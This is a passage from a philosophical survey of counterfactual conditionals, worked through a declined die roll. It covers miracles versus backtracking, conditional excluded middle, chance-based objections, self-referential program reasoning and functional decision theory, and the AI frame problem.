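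Dorr therefore rejects Past. If the gambler had rolled, the laws would have held without exception, and the world would have been very slightly different all the way back. Lewis worried that such differences might be large. Dorr points out that our best deterministic theories are continuous, so two worlds that start close enough together remain as close as we like for any finite period. Small differences also tend to grow, which helps Dorr's account because histories that are almost indistinguishable from h until just before t can then go very different ways. Some of them should include the pattern of firing neurons that makes the gambler roll. This part of the argument relies on a conjecture from statistical mechanics, roughly that once we know the present large-scale state of a system, knowing its large-scale past doesn't help us predict its large-scale future. Dorr doesn't expect a proof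 soon but thinks the success of statistical mechanics supports the conjecture.

Here a "minimal" revision keeps the laws and makes the earlier differences too small to notice. The great advantage for the die game is that this explains where the six outcomes come from in a deterministic world. Dorr argues that for every number on a roulette wheel, some lawful history stays very close to ours until somebody spins the wheel and then produces that number. The same should hold for the faces of a die. In classical models of such devices, the proportion of nearby starting states that lead to each result roughly matches that result's ordinary chance. So a deterministic die can have an outcome set that covers all six faces, and there is a natural reason to give each face a weight of 1/6.

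A drawback of this view is that the remote past would have been different if anyone had done anything differently. Dorr denies that this amounts to causing past events, since one thing can depend counterfactually on another without being caused by it. Lewis needs a similar reply, because his transition period already makes the recent past depend on the present. A few counterfactuals are more awkward because they require more dramatic changes to the past than rolling a die does. If a large comet had hit Washington yesterday, it would have had to be on a different course for weeks or even years, and astronomers would presumably have seen it coming.

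Fernandes also avoids miracles, but by rewinding history to the latest time at which the action was about as likely as not, given certain facts up to then. We then ask how probable the consequence is, given those facts and the action. If Clare had failed to turn up at a café, we would go back to a time before some mishap might have delayed her. This limited backtracking makes it plausible that she would have sent a message to explain. In the die game, if the gambler had rolled, the probability of a six would have been 1/6. Fernandes allows such probabilities even when the laws are deterministic.

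But how far we rewind depends on when the gambler made her decision. If she decided at noon not to roll that evening, we have to go back to noon, before she won 50 at roulette, and we can no longer conclude that she would have gone home ahead whatever the die showed. Fernandes intends the method mainly for reasoning about evidence and warns that questions about what an agent controls may need a different method.

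### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, thinks that Lewis and Dorr both run into trouble over decisions. The argument adapts two bets from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In the first, the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. She has to choose one of these bets:

| | No miracle | Miracle |
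|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

She should obviously take bet a. But suppose she agrees with Lewis. If she takes a, she believes that taking b would have involved a miracle and paid $11. If she takes b, she believes that taking a would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. Either way, b looks better by $1, so if she chooses by what each act would bring about, she will take b and win $1 instead of $10.

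The second bet replaces "no miracle" with "the initial conditions of the universe were c", and the agent is certain that they were c. If she agrees with Dorr, she believes a different choice would have meant different initial conditions, and the same reasoning leads her to take b. Some philosophers reply that these situations are too strange for our judgements about them to be reliable.

Gallow wants to say that neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. To avoid contradiction, Gallow rejects Closure. Each statement is true, but it doesn't follow that the laws and the initial conditions would both have been the same. That sounds like a trick, so Gallow supports it with an account of causal models.

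A causal model contains variables, such as whether the gambler rolls and how much she wins, and equations that describe how some variables determine others. To suppose that she rolls, we change the variable for rolling, recalculate whatever it influences, and leave everything else alone. If rolling doesn't influence whether a miracle occurs, there would still have been no miracle had she rolled. A second model treats the initial conditions the same way.

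But if she could roll only by a miracle, her choice seems to influence whether one occurs. Gallow answers that she could have declined in many slightly different ways. In a deterministic world, each of those would also have required a miracle or a different past. Declining therefore doesn't rule out a miracle, so her choice doesn't determine whether one occurs. This argument requires several histories to count as close when the action is the one she actually performs. Stalnaker, Lewis and clause (c) of Halpern and Moses's definition allow only the actual history in that case.

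Gallow supports the change with an example about Jesus and the Defenestration of Prague, an episode in the religious conflicts of the seventeenth century. If Jesus had not been born, there would have been no Catholic Church and so no defenestration. But his birth didn't determine that the defenestration would happen, because a slightly different birth could have led to a very different European history. To see this, we have to consider other ways he might have been born.

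No single model can include the gambler's choice, the laws and the initial conditions. Gallow requires that the variables in a model be able to take any combination of values, and it is impossible for her to roll if the laws and the initial conditions are both unchanged. The account therefore doesn't settle whether both would have stayed the same if she had rolled.

Gallow says that closeness is intuitive similarity at the time of the action. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz (2023) objects that the actual world is surely more similar to itself than to any world with a miracle in it, and concludes that closeness must measure something else, which Gallow hasn't explained.

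Schwarz also asks about three deals. The first pays $1 if there is no miracle and costs $1 if there is. The second pays $1 if the initial conditions are c and costs $1 if they are not. By Gallow's account, an agent who is certain that there is no miracle and that the initial conditions are c should accept each deal. The third pays $2 if both conditions hold, $1 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Gallow has no model for this deal and so no recommendation. He replies that a bet that a coin won't land heads and a bet that it won't land tails can each be worth taking, while a bet that it will land neither way is worthless. But Schwarz's third deal always pays at least as much as the first two together, so it is hard to see why anyone should accept those two and hesitate over the third.

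Another of Schwarz's examples led Gallow to concede a fault in the 2023 paper. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. An agent declines to bet that some past event never happened. If the number had been 0 and the initial conditions the same, the event would not have happened and she would have made the bet. A model that includes only the general form of the laws implies that if she had made the bet, the event would never have happened. Gallow replies by restoring a stricter condition from an earlier paper, which requires a model to remain correct in the revised worlds as well. Schwarz finds this odd, since a world with a miracle may well have a different causal structure from ours.

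Chance causes a further difficulty. Suppose someone turns down a bet on heads and the coin lands heads. Gallow's account implies that she would have won if she had bet, as long as betting doesn't influence the toss. Schwarz supposes that the coin-tosser used the right hand but would have used the left if she had bet. That would have been a different toss, so it is far from clear that she would have won. Gallow answers that betting influences the toss in this case, so the original model no longer applies. According to Schwarz, however, Gallow's conditions detect only influence that fixes the result, and the chance of heads may be the same with either hand. Gallow deals only with deterministic influence in the paper and agrees that a more general treatment is needed. Until there is one, the account has no clear answer for the declined roll, because rolling a die influences the result without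 fixing it.

### Agents that know their own program

The gambler's roll is possible, even if it requires a miracle or a different past. For a computer program, the alternative may be impossible in a stronger sense. What a deterministic program does with a given input is a mathematical fact. If the program declines, it is as impossible for that same program to roll on the same input as it is for seven to be even. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles.

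A program that knows its own code can easily go wrong here. If it is certain that it will decline, then "if I roll, I will lose everything" is true as a material conditional, simply because it won't roll. If the program treats this as a reason to decline, it declines because it was already certain that it would.

The program doesn't even need to start out certain. Let P be the statement "if this program rolls, it loses money", read as a material conditional. Suppose the program has unlimited time, declines if there is a proof of P, and otherwise rolls.

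1. If there is a proof of P, the program declines.
2. If it declines, it doesn't roll, so P is true.
3. So if there is a proof of P, P is true. The program can prove this from its own code.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any standard system of arithmetic that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P" can also prove P.
5. So there is a proof of P, and the program declines.

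This argument doesn't depend on the die, so the program would decline even if all six faces were sixes. The program is like Frank with his lottery tickets, in that its only reason for declining is that it declines. Halpern and Moses avoid a similar problem by also considering runs that the agent's own program never produces.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that changing only a program's output and leaving everything else alone, as in a causal model, ignores logical connections. They consider two identical programs, each of which can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither program's action causes the other's, so a program that changes only its own action will assume that the other cooperates with some fixed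 probability p. Cooperating then gives 2p on average and defecting gives 2p + 1, so both programs defect and each gets 1. But identical programs cannot act differently. Soares and Fallenstein think that a program should calculate what would happen if the shared algorithm had a different output, in which case cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1. Many decision theorists disagree and regard defecting as rational even here.

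To make this precise, Soares and Fallenstein first consider adding logical connections to a causal graph, but they don't know how to find every copy of an algorithm in the world, or how changing one algorithm should affect others that only partly resemble it. Their second attempt is a program that searches for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks whether it can prove that some action leads to each one, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

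The conditionals in these proofs are still material, but the order of the search protects the program when it reasons about itself. Suppose it could prove that it won't take a certain action. Then it could also prove, vacuously, that this action leads to the best outcome on the list. It would have to take that action, which would contradict the proof, or take another action that also provably leads to the best outcome. So either it gets the best outcome or it never finds a vacuous proof.

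This protection disappears when the program evaluates a different program. Suppose that High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and that the other program always chooses Low. Since it provably never chooses Med, it is vacuously provable that if it chooses Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the search reaches Med before High, it will wrongly identify Med as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein call such failures troubling and doubt that logical implication is the right way to understand counterpossibles.

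The method also fails in the die game. The outcomes from best to worst are 12, 0 and −1. If the die is fair, there is a proof that declining leads to 0 but no proof that rolling leads to 12, so the program declines, although rolling is worth 7/6 on average. Soares and Fallenstein recognise that random environments are a problem. A program that calculated expected payoffs instead would need the probability of each outcome given an action that it may be certain not to take, so the original question would remain.

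We can avoid the contradiction by letting the program vary with the action. If the agent had rolled, its code would have been different, which is possible. As in Dorr's account, this changes the past, because somebody must have written the other program. But many programs would have rolled, and it is unclear which one to consider. If the designers would have written such a program only for a casino with generous dice, the supposition also changes the die, and the agent is backtracking again. The answer is therefore 1/6 only if we choose a different program and keep the casino the same.

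Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky, Soares and Benjamin Levinstein developed, asks what would happen if the agent's decision algorithm had a different output. Its supporters admit that they have no satisfactory theory of counterpossibles. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that they often don't need one. "The agent's decision algorithm" can mean the particular mathematical function that the agent actually uses, or whichever function she uses in the history under consideration. On the second reading, the agent's algorithm could have had a different output, because she might have used a different algorithm. This is enough to support taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, which is what supporters want. The second reading also suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they use.

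An artificial agent that can read its own code may be certain that it would use the same algorithm whatever the output. In that case the two readings coincide, and the agent does need counterpossibles. Kocurek mentions several ways to understand them, including closeness orders that contain impossible worlds, and prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. This approach also lets an agent suppose a contradiction without breaking the laws of probability. The agent might seem to give both a statement and its negation a probability of 1, but Kocurek distinguishes the agent's own "not" from the "not" in which we state those laws. It remains unclear which of the countless reinterpretations the agent should consider.

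In functional decision theory, a minimal change alters the algorithm's output and whatever depends on it, which can include earlier predictions. If the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and the agent can see the million dollars, the theory still recommends leaving the thousand in the other box, because the million would probably not have been there if the algorithm had chosen both boxes. Kocurek notes that many people find this very counterintuitive. In the die game, nobody has predicted what the gambler will do. As long as her algorithm's output affects only whether she rolls, the chance of a six is still 1/6.

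## One outcome or a set of outcomes

On Lewis's account, a small miracle leads the gambler to roll, and on Dorr's, a slightly different past does, but both accounts can yield six equally close histories, one for each face of the die. If we call them h₁ to h₆, then F(h, t, roll) = {h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆}. (Each stands for a great many histories, because the die can stop anywhere on the table.) We still have to decide what this tie implies about "if she had rolled, it would have landed six".

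As before, Lewis counts "if she had rolled, C would have been the case" as true when C holds in every history in the outcome set. For "C might have been the case", one such history is enough. For the declined roll, these two rules give the following results:

| If she had rolled, ... | Histories in which the die does this | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| it would have landed six | h₆ | false |
| it would not have landed six | h₁ to h₅ | false |
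| it might have landed six | h₆ | true |
| it would have landed on a number from one to six | h₁ to h₆ | true |

On Lewis's account, "it would have landed six" and "it would not have landed six" are both false, so he has to give up conditional excluded middle. This is the principle that, for any A that could have been true, either "if A were true, C would be true" or "if A were true, C would not be true" is true. Loading the die would not change these verdicts, as long as every face remained possible.

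Lewis's rules make "would" and "might" duals, so "it might have landed six" is true exactly when "it would not have landed six" is false. Mandelkern points out in *Talking about worlds* that anyone who accepts both duality and conditional excluded middle has to infer "would" from "might". The die might have landed six, so by duality it is false that it would not have landed six, and by conditional excluded middle it would have landed six. The same reasoning shows that it would have landed two, so it is hard to accept both principles. Lewis kept duality and Stalnaker kept conditional excluded middle.

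### None of them would have won

Ordinary English supports Stalnaker more than a reader might conclude from the table. He noted that people normally contradict a counterfactual by denying its second half. Someone who disagrees with "if Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" will answer that we would be in it.

The linguist James Higginbotham found stronger evidence in sentences about groups. Suppose that 36 gamblers could each have rolled a fair die, and all declined. "None of them would have won if they had rolled" seems to mean the same as "all of them would have lost if they had rolled". Both sound rash, since the probability of 36 losses in a row is about one in 700. Under Lewis's rules, however, the first sentence is true and the second is false, because it is false of each gambler that he would have won and also false that he would have lost.

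According to Todd, Rabern and Schwarz in *Illusions of Commutativity*, many other words behave the same way. "No one here should leave" seems to mean the same as "everyone here should stay", yet some people may be free to do either. "No student thinks they passed" sounds like "every student thinks they failed", but a student may have no opinion, just as a typical two-year-old neither believes nor disbelieves that Homer was a real person.

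Todd and colleagues suggest that people usually make such statements in answer to a question. Someone who asks whether an unflipped coin would have landed heads or tails assumes that one of these would have happened, so denying one suggests the other. The effect is weaker when the speaker stresses "would", as in "None of the coins *would* have landed heads." They don't think the linguistic evidence is decisive for either side. They also set aside an argument from probability, which is harder for them to answer.

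### One history, but no fact about which

It seems arbitrary to select a single history when six are equally good. Stalnaker replies that closeness is vague in the same way as many ordinary words (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*). If a car's colour is on the border between blue and green, the car counts as blue on some acceptable ways of making "blue" precise and not on others, so we may say it is indeterminate whether the car is blue.

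Similarly, we can make closeness precise in at least six ways, each putting a different one of h₁ to h₆ first. On the method called supervaluation, a sentence is true if it is true on all of these sharpenings, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "It would have landed six" is true on one sharpening and false on the other five, so it is neither true nor false. "Either it would have landed six or it would not have landed six" is true on every sharpening, so it is true. Stalnaker can therefore keep conditional excluded middle, though he must accept that an "either-or" statement can be true when neither half is.

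He also needs a different account of "might". He takes "if she had rolled, it might have landed six" to mean roughly "it might be that, if she had rolled, it would have landed six". This usually expresses the speaker's uncertainty and isn't the negation of a "would" statement. It still sounds contradictory to add that the die would have landed two, but so does "it's raining and it might not be raining", even though it can be raining while someone doubts it.

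There may also be no closest history. Lewis draws a line one inch long and asks us to suppose that it were longer. For any length over an inch, a slightly shorter length that is still over an inch would be a smaller change. The same can happen with an action, as when the gambler threw the die exactly one metre and we ask what would have happened if she had thrown it farther. On the simplest measure of closeness, the outcome set is then empty, which makes every "would" statement true and every "might" statement false.

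Lewis's full definition avoids this. Roughly, "would C" is true if some history with the action and C is closer than every history with the action but without C. But this implies that if she had thrown the die more than a metre, it would have gone less than 1.1 metres, less than 1.01 metres, less than 1.001 metres, and so on without end. No distance over a metre satisfies all of these. For this reason, John Pollock and Hans Herzberger insisted that there is always a closest history. Stalnaker replies to Lewis that most conversations ignore such minute differences.

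The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Eric Swanson (2012) with showing how a defender of Stalnaker can handle Lewis's line. Roughly, each sharpening may select one throw that is close enough, even though other throws are closer. The die goes a definite distance on each sharpening, so conditional excluded middle holds, but it is indeterminate exactly how far the die would have gone.

### Are most counterfactuals false?

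In a story by Stalnaker, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, but somebody runs off with it before they can see the result. Tweedledee is sure that it landed heads, Tweedledum is sure that it landed tails, and one of them is right. In a second version, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thinks that neither of them is right. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, argues that both are even wrong. He thinks that anyone who claims the coin would have landed heads misunderstands what it means for a toss to be a matter of chance.

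Hájek would deny that the coin would have landed heads even if tails had only one chance in a million. And if quantum mechanics is right, such small chances are everywhere. A billiard ball might pass through another, and a person who jumps might not come down. So on his view, "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false, along with most of the counterfactuals that people use every day. By the same standard, it is false that the gambler's die would have landed on a number from one to six, since it has a tiny chance of not landing at all.

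Hájek shows that we can't solve this problem by ignoring very small chances and saying that whatever is likely enough would happen, because no threshold for "likely enough" works. Suppose that an outcome would happen whenever its chance is above 80%. If a fair die had been rolled, its chance of not landing on one would have been 5/6, or about 83%, so it would not have landed on one. By the same reasoning, it would not have landed on two, three, four, five or six, so it would have landed on no face at all. The same contradiction arises for any threshold t below 1 in a fair lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets, because each ticket would lose and yet one of them would win.

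This argument relies on the principle that if A would bring about B and A would bring about C, then A would bring about both. Hájek calls this agglomeration, and it is very hard to deny. Any rule that checks whether something holds in every outcome in a set satisfies it.

Lewis excludes strange events differently, by counting quasi-miracles as departures from the actual world even though they break no law. A quasi-miracle is a remarkable pattern of chance events that seem coordinated. Histories in which a jumper floats away would then be less close than histories in which she lands. Hájek objects that what people find remarkable is a poor basis for an objective theory. The proposal also rules out too much. It implies that if a fair coin were tossed 100 times, it would not land heads every time, since that would be remarkable. It implies the same about every series of 100 tosses, however many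 series we imagine. But with enough series, it would be very remarkable if none came up all heads.

Hájek also objects to closeness itself. In one example, a machine will destroy the world if a coin lands tails and do nothing if it lands heads, but nobody tosses the coin. A history in which it lands heads seems much closer to ours than one in which the world ends, so it seems to follow that the coin would have landed heads if tossed. Lewis can avoid this by giving no weight to approximate similarity after the toss, though he had left open whether it should have a little. Clause (b) of Halpern and Moses's definition also avoids it, because their outcome set depends on a shared past and on what the environment's protocol permits, not on how the future looks. Hájek replies that such a relation should no longer be called "similarity", but this matters little if we only want to know what an action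 would do.

He thinks determinism doesn't save ordinary counterfactuals either, because their antecedents are imprecise. "If I were to jump" covers an enormous number of slightly different jumps, and a few of them start from arrangements of molecules that lead, under deterministic laws, to something bizarre. Dorr similarly used tiny differences in the past to get all six faces of the die.

The weakest part of Hájek's case is the step from "might not" to the falsity of "would". One of his reasons for it is that it sounds redundant to say that the coin might not land heads and then add "furthermore, it's not true that it would". If the "might not" and "would" statements are about the same chance, he is right that they conflict. But on Stalnaker's reading, a "might not" statement can be true while the corresponding "would" statement is indeterminate rather than false.

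Wawer and Wroński support Stalnaker's reading with an account of assertion. On their theory, a counterfactual's truth can depend on which of the tied histories the selection function selects. Someone who asserts the counterfactual at a given moment speaks truly only if it is true whichever of those histories the function selects. If people should assert only what they can assert truly, nobody should assert that the die would have landed six. Pointing out that it might have landed two is therefore a good objection to the assertion, but it doesn't show that the counterfactual is false.

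A theory of this kind changes the verdict on ordinary counterfactuals from "false" to "neither true nor false", so they still aren't true. If the outcome set contains a history in which the jumper floats away, Stalnaker cannot call "if I were to jump, I would come down" true either.

Jonathan Bennett considered a more generous standard, on which a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in almost all the relevant histories. In the lecture *Counterfactuals*, Edgington (2008) points out that this standard leads back to the lottery problem. It also makes truth depend on arbitrary cut-offs. The claim that n tosses of a coin would have produced heads at least once would switch from false to true at some particular value of n. Because chances change, the claim that a patient would survive an operation on Friday could be true on Monday, false on Tuesday and true again on Wednesday.

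Leitgeb's *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals* (2012) also bases the truth of counterfactuals on objective chance. He wants many ordinary counterfactuals to be true, or at least approximately true. Approximate truth may be enough for most purposes. Hájek himself allows that people can properly assert most of the counterfactuals he considers false, which makes his conclusion less alarming. But we would then need to explain why people can properly assert that a jumper would come down but not that a die would land six. The obvious explanation is that the first outcome is far more probable, and neither Lewis's rules nor Stalnaker's use probabilities.

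### How confident to be

When asked how likely it is that the die would have landed six, most people will answer 1/6. This is a serious problem for the set-valued rule. On that rule, anyone who knows how the game works can be certain that "it would have landed six" is false, because h₆ is only one of six histories in the outcome set, so her credence in it should be 0.

Mandelkern uses this to argue against duality. Mark holds a fair coin and doesn't flip it. Jack says that if Mark had flipped it, it would have landed heads. Sue says that if Mark had flipped it, it might have landed tails. According to Mandelkern, most people put the probability that Jack is right at 50% and the probability that Sue is right at close to 100%. But under duality, exactly one of them is right, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

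Some people tell Mandelkern that they can hear Jack's statement as certainly false, especially with stress on "would". He answers that it is at least reasonable to give it a probability of 50%, and that duality rules this out. If Mark's coin had tails on both sides, everybody should be certain that Jack is wrong, and that case seems quite different from the original.

A defender of the set-valued rule can say that people are answering a different question. *Credences for strict conditionals* illustrates this response with "if the die came up even, it came up two". People who give this sentence a probability of 1/3 may be judging that if the die came up even, there was a 1 in 3 chance that it came up two. The gambler's credence of 1/6 would then apply to the outcome under the supposition, rather than to the whole conditional. She could be certain that the die would have had a 1/6 chance of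 landing six, and also certain that "it would have landed six" is false.

Mandelkern replies that he asked how likely it was that what Jack said was true, and that it is strange to suppose that people cannot even think about this question. Edgington adds that the translation doesn't always work. A doctor may think it 90% likely that an operation would have cured a patient, while thinking that the operation could have gone in several ways, some with little chance of success, so she doesn't believe that the chance would have been 90% in every relevant history. It also sounds contradictory for her to say that "he would have been cured" is certainly false, but that it is 90% likely that he would have been cured.

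The same judgements support conditional excluded middle. People give "it would have landed six" a probability of 1/6 and "it would not have landed six" a probability of 5/6. The two cannot both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, as we should expect if one of them is always true.

But Stalnaker's own theory doesn't explain the number 1/6. If "it would have landed six" is neither true nor false, someone who knows this can be certain that it isn't true, just as she could on Lewis's theory. Edgington complains that a great many counterfactuals come out as just "indeterminate", which doesn't help anyone wondering how likely they are. She says that several attempts to add a theory of probability, including her own, all ran into difficulties.

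We could instead say that one of the six histories is the one that would have happened, although nobody can find out which. John Hawthorne has defended a view of this kind. A credence of 1/6 then makes sense as ordinary uncertainty about a hidden fact. The gambler who declined would be in much the same position as one who has rolled a die under a cup.

This view implies that there are many strange facts. Todd and colleagues imagine 100 exactly similar coins that nobody ever flips. If there is a fact about how each would have landed, then presumably some would have landed heads and others tails, even though nothing about the coins or their surroundings explains the difference. No experiment could discover these facts, and they don't appear in physics. Jeremy Goodman accepts a consequence of this sort in *Consequences of conditional excluded middle*. He argues that conditional excluded middle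 is valid and that physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, is therefore false. Most people will find it easier to doubt conditional excluded middle than to give up physicalism.

Edgington avoids the dilemma by denying that counterfactuals are true or false. On her suppositional view, someone who says "if she had rolled, it would have landed six" is considering the outcome "six" under the supposition of a roll, not describing a fact. The speaker's confidence in the conditional is the conditional probability of a six given a roll. This is usually the probability from an earlier point of view, when a roll was still possible, so it doesn't matter that the speaker is now certain that nobody rolled.

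Edgington doesn't think this number is the probability that any statement is true, and an example shows why. Suppose that just before t there were twelve equally probable histories, six in which the gambler declines and six in which she rolls, one for each face. To find the conditional probability, we discard the histories in which she declines and take the proportion of sixes among the rest, which is 1/6. "Either she declines or it lands six" is true in seven of the original twelve histories, and "she rolls and it lands six" is true in one, so their probabilities are 7/12 and 1/12, not 1/6. Edgington compares this with "most gamblers lose", which is about the proportion of losers among gamblers and can't be restated as a claim about most things in general.

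She also thinks that "would" should match "will". A doctor says that a patient has about a 90% chance of being cured if he has the operation. He refuses it, and nothing else changes. The doctor can now say that it is very likely he would have been cured if he had had the operation. It would be odd if the doctor had to become certain that this conditional was false merely because the patient refused.

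In practice, this view is close to Lewis's. Both require a set of relevant histories and a decision about what stays the same when we suppose that the gambler rolls. Lewis asks whether every relevant history contains a six, while Edgington asks how probable a six is among them. Her question is more useful for calculating expected payoff.

But denying that counterfactuals have truth values makes logic harder. We usually say that an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and Edgington accepts that we can no longer say this about arguments that contain counterfactuals. There is also no ready-made theory of more complicated sentences, such as "if she would have won if she had rolled, she was foolish to decline". A theory that assigns truth values to counterfactuals can usually handle such sentences without much extra work.

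Wawer and Wroński's theory keeps more of the logic. It also preserves the distinction between "it would have landed heads" and "it would necessarily have landed heads", which Lewis's theory loses. For a fair coin that nobody tossed, Wawer and Wroński give the plain statement a credence of about 0.5 and the "necessarily" statement a credence of about 0. On their theory, the "necessarily" statement is false, because some tied history contains tails, while the plain statement is neither true nor false. Anyone entitled to assert one is entitled to assert the other, which they think explains why philosophers have confused the two.

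Their definitions don't explain the 0.5, because they give the selection functions no weights. If we gave each of the gambler's six histories a weight of 1/6, "it would have landed six" would be true on choices with a total weight of 1/6, which is the number Edgington gets. But Wawer and Wroński say that the sentence isn't true when somebody uses it, so this weight is more like a measure of how close the sentence comes to being true than the probability that it is true. They would still have to explain why our confidence should follow that measure.

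### When she did roll

In the rolled-two case, the gambler rolls the die and gets a two. Under Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories, and under Halpern and Moses's clause for actions already performed, the only history to consider is the actual one, so "If she rolled, it would land two" is automatically true. More generally, a counterfactual is true whenever both its halves are true, a principle philosophers call conjunction conditionalization.

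Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia support opposite answers. Suppose a friend tells you that if you were to bet on heads, you would win. You bet, the coin lands heads, and your friend says, "See, I was right!" This seems fair, though it was only a lucky guess. But it sounds wrong to infer, from the fact that a fair coin was flipped and landed heads, that if it had been flipped, it would have landed heads. Stalnaker and Lewis accept the inference and attribute its oddness to how people use conditionals in conversation.

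Bennett preferred to let other histories tie with the actual one when chance is involved. Even when the die was rolled and landed two, the outcome set could then contain all six faces. "It would land two" would be false and "it might land two" true, as in the case where the roll was declined. This removes the awkward contrast between the two cases. It also keeps the ordinary rule that if A and "if A, would C" are both true, so is C, because the actual history is still in the set.

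Walters and Williams (2013), in *An Argument for Conjunction Conditionalization*, argue that people who accept the rest of Lewis's theory cannot easily take this way out. Their argument combines standard principles about closeness with a plausible claim about events that have nothing to do with each other. A version of it works for the die. Suppose that a dog barked outside the casino while the gambler was rolling her two, and that the dog and the die had no influence on each other. It seems that:

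1. If the dog had barked, she would still have rolled.
2. If she had rolled, the dog would still have barked.
3. If the dog had barked, the die would still have landed two.

Under every closeness order, if B would have been true had A been true, and vice versa, then whatever would have been true given one would also have been true given the other. So if she had rolled, the die would have landed two.

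One could resist by denying that the die would still have landed two if the dog had barked. But then the bark might have changed the result of a roll it had no influence on. Most people in this debate find that hard to believe, and they also want to say that someone who turned down the side bet would have won if they had taken it.

Another way is to reject the principle about closeness. *Walters on Conjunction Conditionalization* (Ahmed 2011) offers counterexamples to it and to a second principle Walters had used, that if A would bring B and would also bring C, then A and B together would bring C. *Reply to Ahmed* (Walters 2011) defends the argument. Both principles hold for any closeness order, so a successful counterexample to either would undermine not just the treatment of true antecedents but any evaluation of counterfactuals by ranking histories.

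Leitgeb rejects conjunction conditionalization for a different reason. He takes the truth of a counterfactual to depend on chances, so it doesn't depend on how the die actually landed. But this also gives up an ordinary rule that Bennett's approach preserves, that a true conditional with a true antecedent has a true consequent. Suppose a die is so heavily loaded that "if she rolled, it would land six" counts as true, but she rolls and gets a two. The conditional is still true, even though its antecedent is true and its consequent is false. This is a serious drawback of treating rolled and unrolled dice alike.

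## Why minimal change gives wrong results for random actions

Lewis, Stalnaker and Edgington disagree about "it would have landed six", but all three assume that a roll could have produced any of the six faces. Computer scientists who tried to calculate the results of actions by making the smallest possible change to the world found that this method can rule out some of the possible outcomes before anyone compares them.

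### The frame problem

Suppose a programmer wants a robot to predict what will happen if it moves a lamp from the table to the floor. The programmer can easily state that the lamp will be on the floor, but the robot must also predict that the door will still be open and the walls will still be white. A theory of action has to specify what stays the same, and the difficulty of doing this is called the frame problem. With 20 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need almost 20,000 statements such as "moving the lamp does not change the colour of the walls". *Nondeterministic Actions and the Frame Problem* (Boutilier and Friedman, 1995) says that we would prefer a system that can "fill in the blanks" by treating whatever we don't mention as unchanged.

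Actions have side effects, so the robot can't assume that an action changes only what its description mentions. Ginsberg and Smith point out in *Reasoning About Action II* that moving a bookcase also moves everything on it, and that in its new position the bookcase may cover a heating duct or a picture. Nobody wants to list all these effects in advance. Ginsberg and Smith propose that the result of an action is the nearest possible world in which its explicit consequences hold, citing Lewis for the idea of possible worlds.

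*Reasoning about action. I* (1988) presents the possible worlds approach as a solution to the frame problem. The approach starts from a list of sentences that describes the world. Some sentences are protected from removal, such as the rule that nothing can be in two places at once. To find out what an action does, we add its consequences to the list and remove just enough unprotected sentences to avoid a contradiction. Moving the lamp from the table to the floor adds "the lamp is on the floor", which forces us to remove "the lamp is on the table", and everything else stays. If several minimal removals would avoid the contradiction, we keep only the sentences that survive in all of them.

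### The world and its description

Winslett (1988) argues in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* that Ginsberg and Smith confuse the world with its description. A small change to the list of sentences describing the world may not be a small change to the world itself.

Her example is the living room of Aunt Agatha, who has a robot servant and two ventilation ducts in the floor. The television is on the floor, and Agatha asks the robot to put it on one of the ducts. The list now contains "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2". She then asks for duct 1, so the list gains "the television is on duct 1". When she remembers that the heat from duct 1 melts the television's plastic feet, she asks the robot to take it off. This contradicts "the television is on duct 1", so that sentence is removed, but it doesn't contradict the older "or" sentence, which stays. The list now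 implies that the television is on duct 2, when in fact it could be anywhere except duct 1. The "or" sentence only recorded an earlier request, but the method kept it as if it were a separate fact about the room.

The results also depend on which facts we write down explicitly. If a newspaper covers duct 2 and the robot puts the television on duct 1, either the room becomes stuffy or the newspaper moves. The method allows both results if the list contains the sentence "the room is not stuffy". If we leave this sentence out because it follows from the others, the newspaper has to stay and the room becomes stuffy. Adding every logical consequence of the list first does not solve the problem, because Winslett proves that any action that contradicts the list would then remove everything except its own effect, the protected sentences and whatever follows from them.

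She therefore applies minimal change to states of the world. A state settles, for every basic fact, whether that fact holds at a given time. Let M be a state the world might be in, and let S be the effect of the action. In her possible models approach, a state M′ is a possible result if it meets two conditions:

1. S and all the protected sentences are true in M′.
2. No other state that satisfies condition 1 differs from M in only some of the facts in which M′ differs from M.

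The second condition compares sets of changed facts by inclusion, not by size. A result that changes only the lamp is preferred to one that changes the lamp and the door. But a result that changes only the lamp is not preferred to one that changes the door and the window, because neither set contains the other. If we are unsure what state the world is in, we apply the two conditions to each possible state and collect the results. Logically equivalent descriptions then always give the same answer.

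The approach gives some surprising results even when nothing happens by chance. Suppose the television is on duct 1, a bird cage is on the other duct, and the robot moves the television to the floor. We expect duct 1 to be clear and the room to be fresh. But the newspaper might also fly onto duct 1, which changes the newspaper's position and leaves the duct blocked and the room stuffy. Neither set of changes includes the other, so both results count as minimal. Winslett can exclude the flying newspaper by specifying that changes of location matter more than changes in ventilation. The person who describes the room therefore has to know some physics as well as the rule about minimal change.

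### The die that stays where it is

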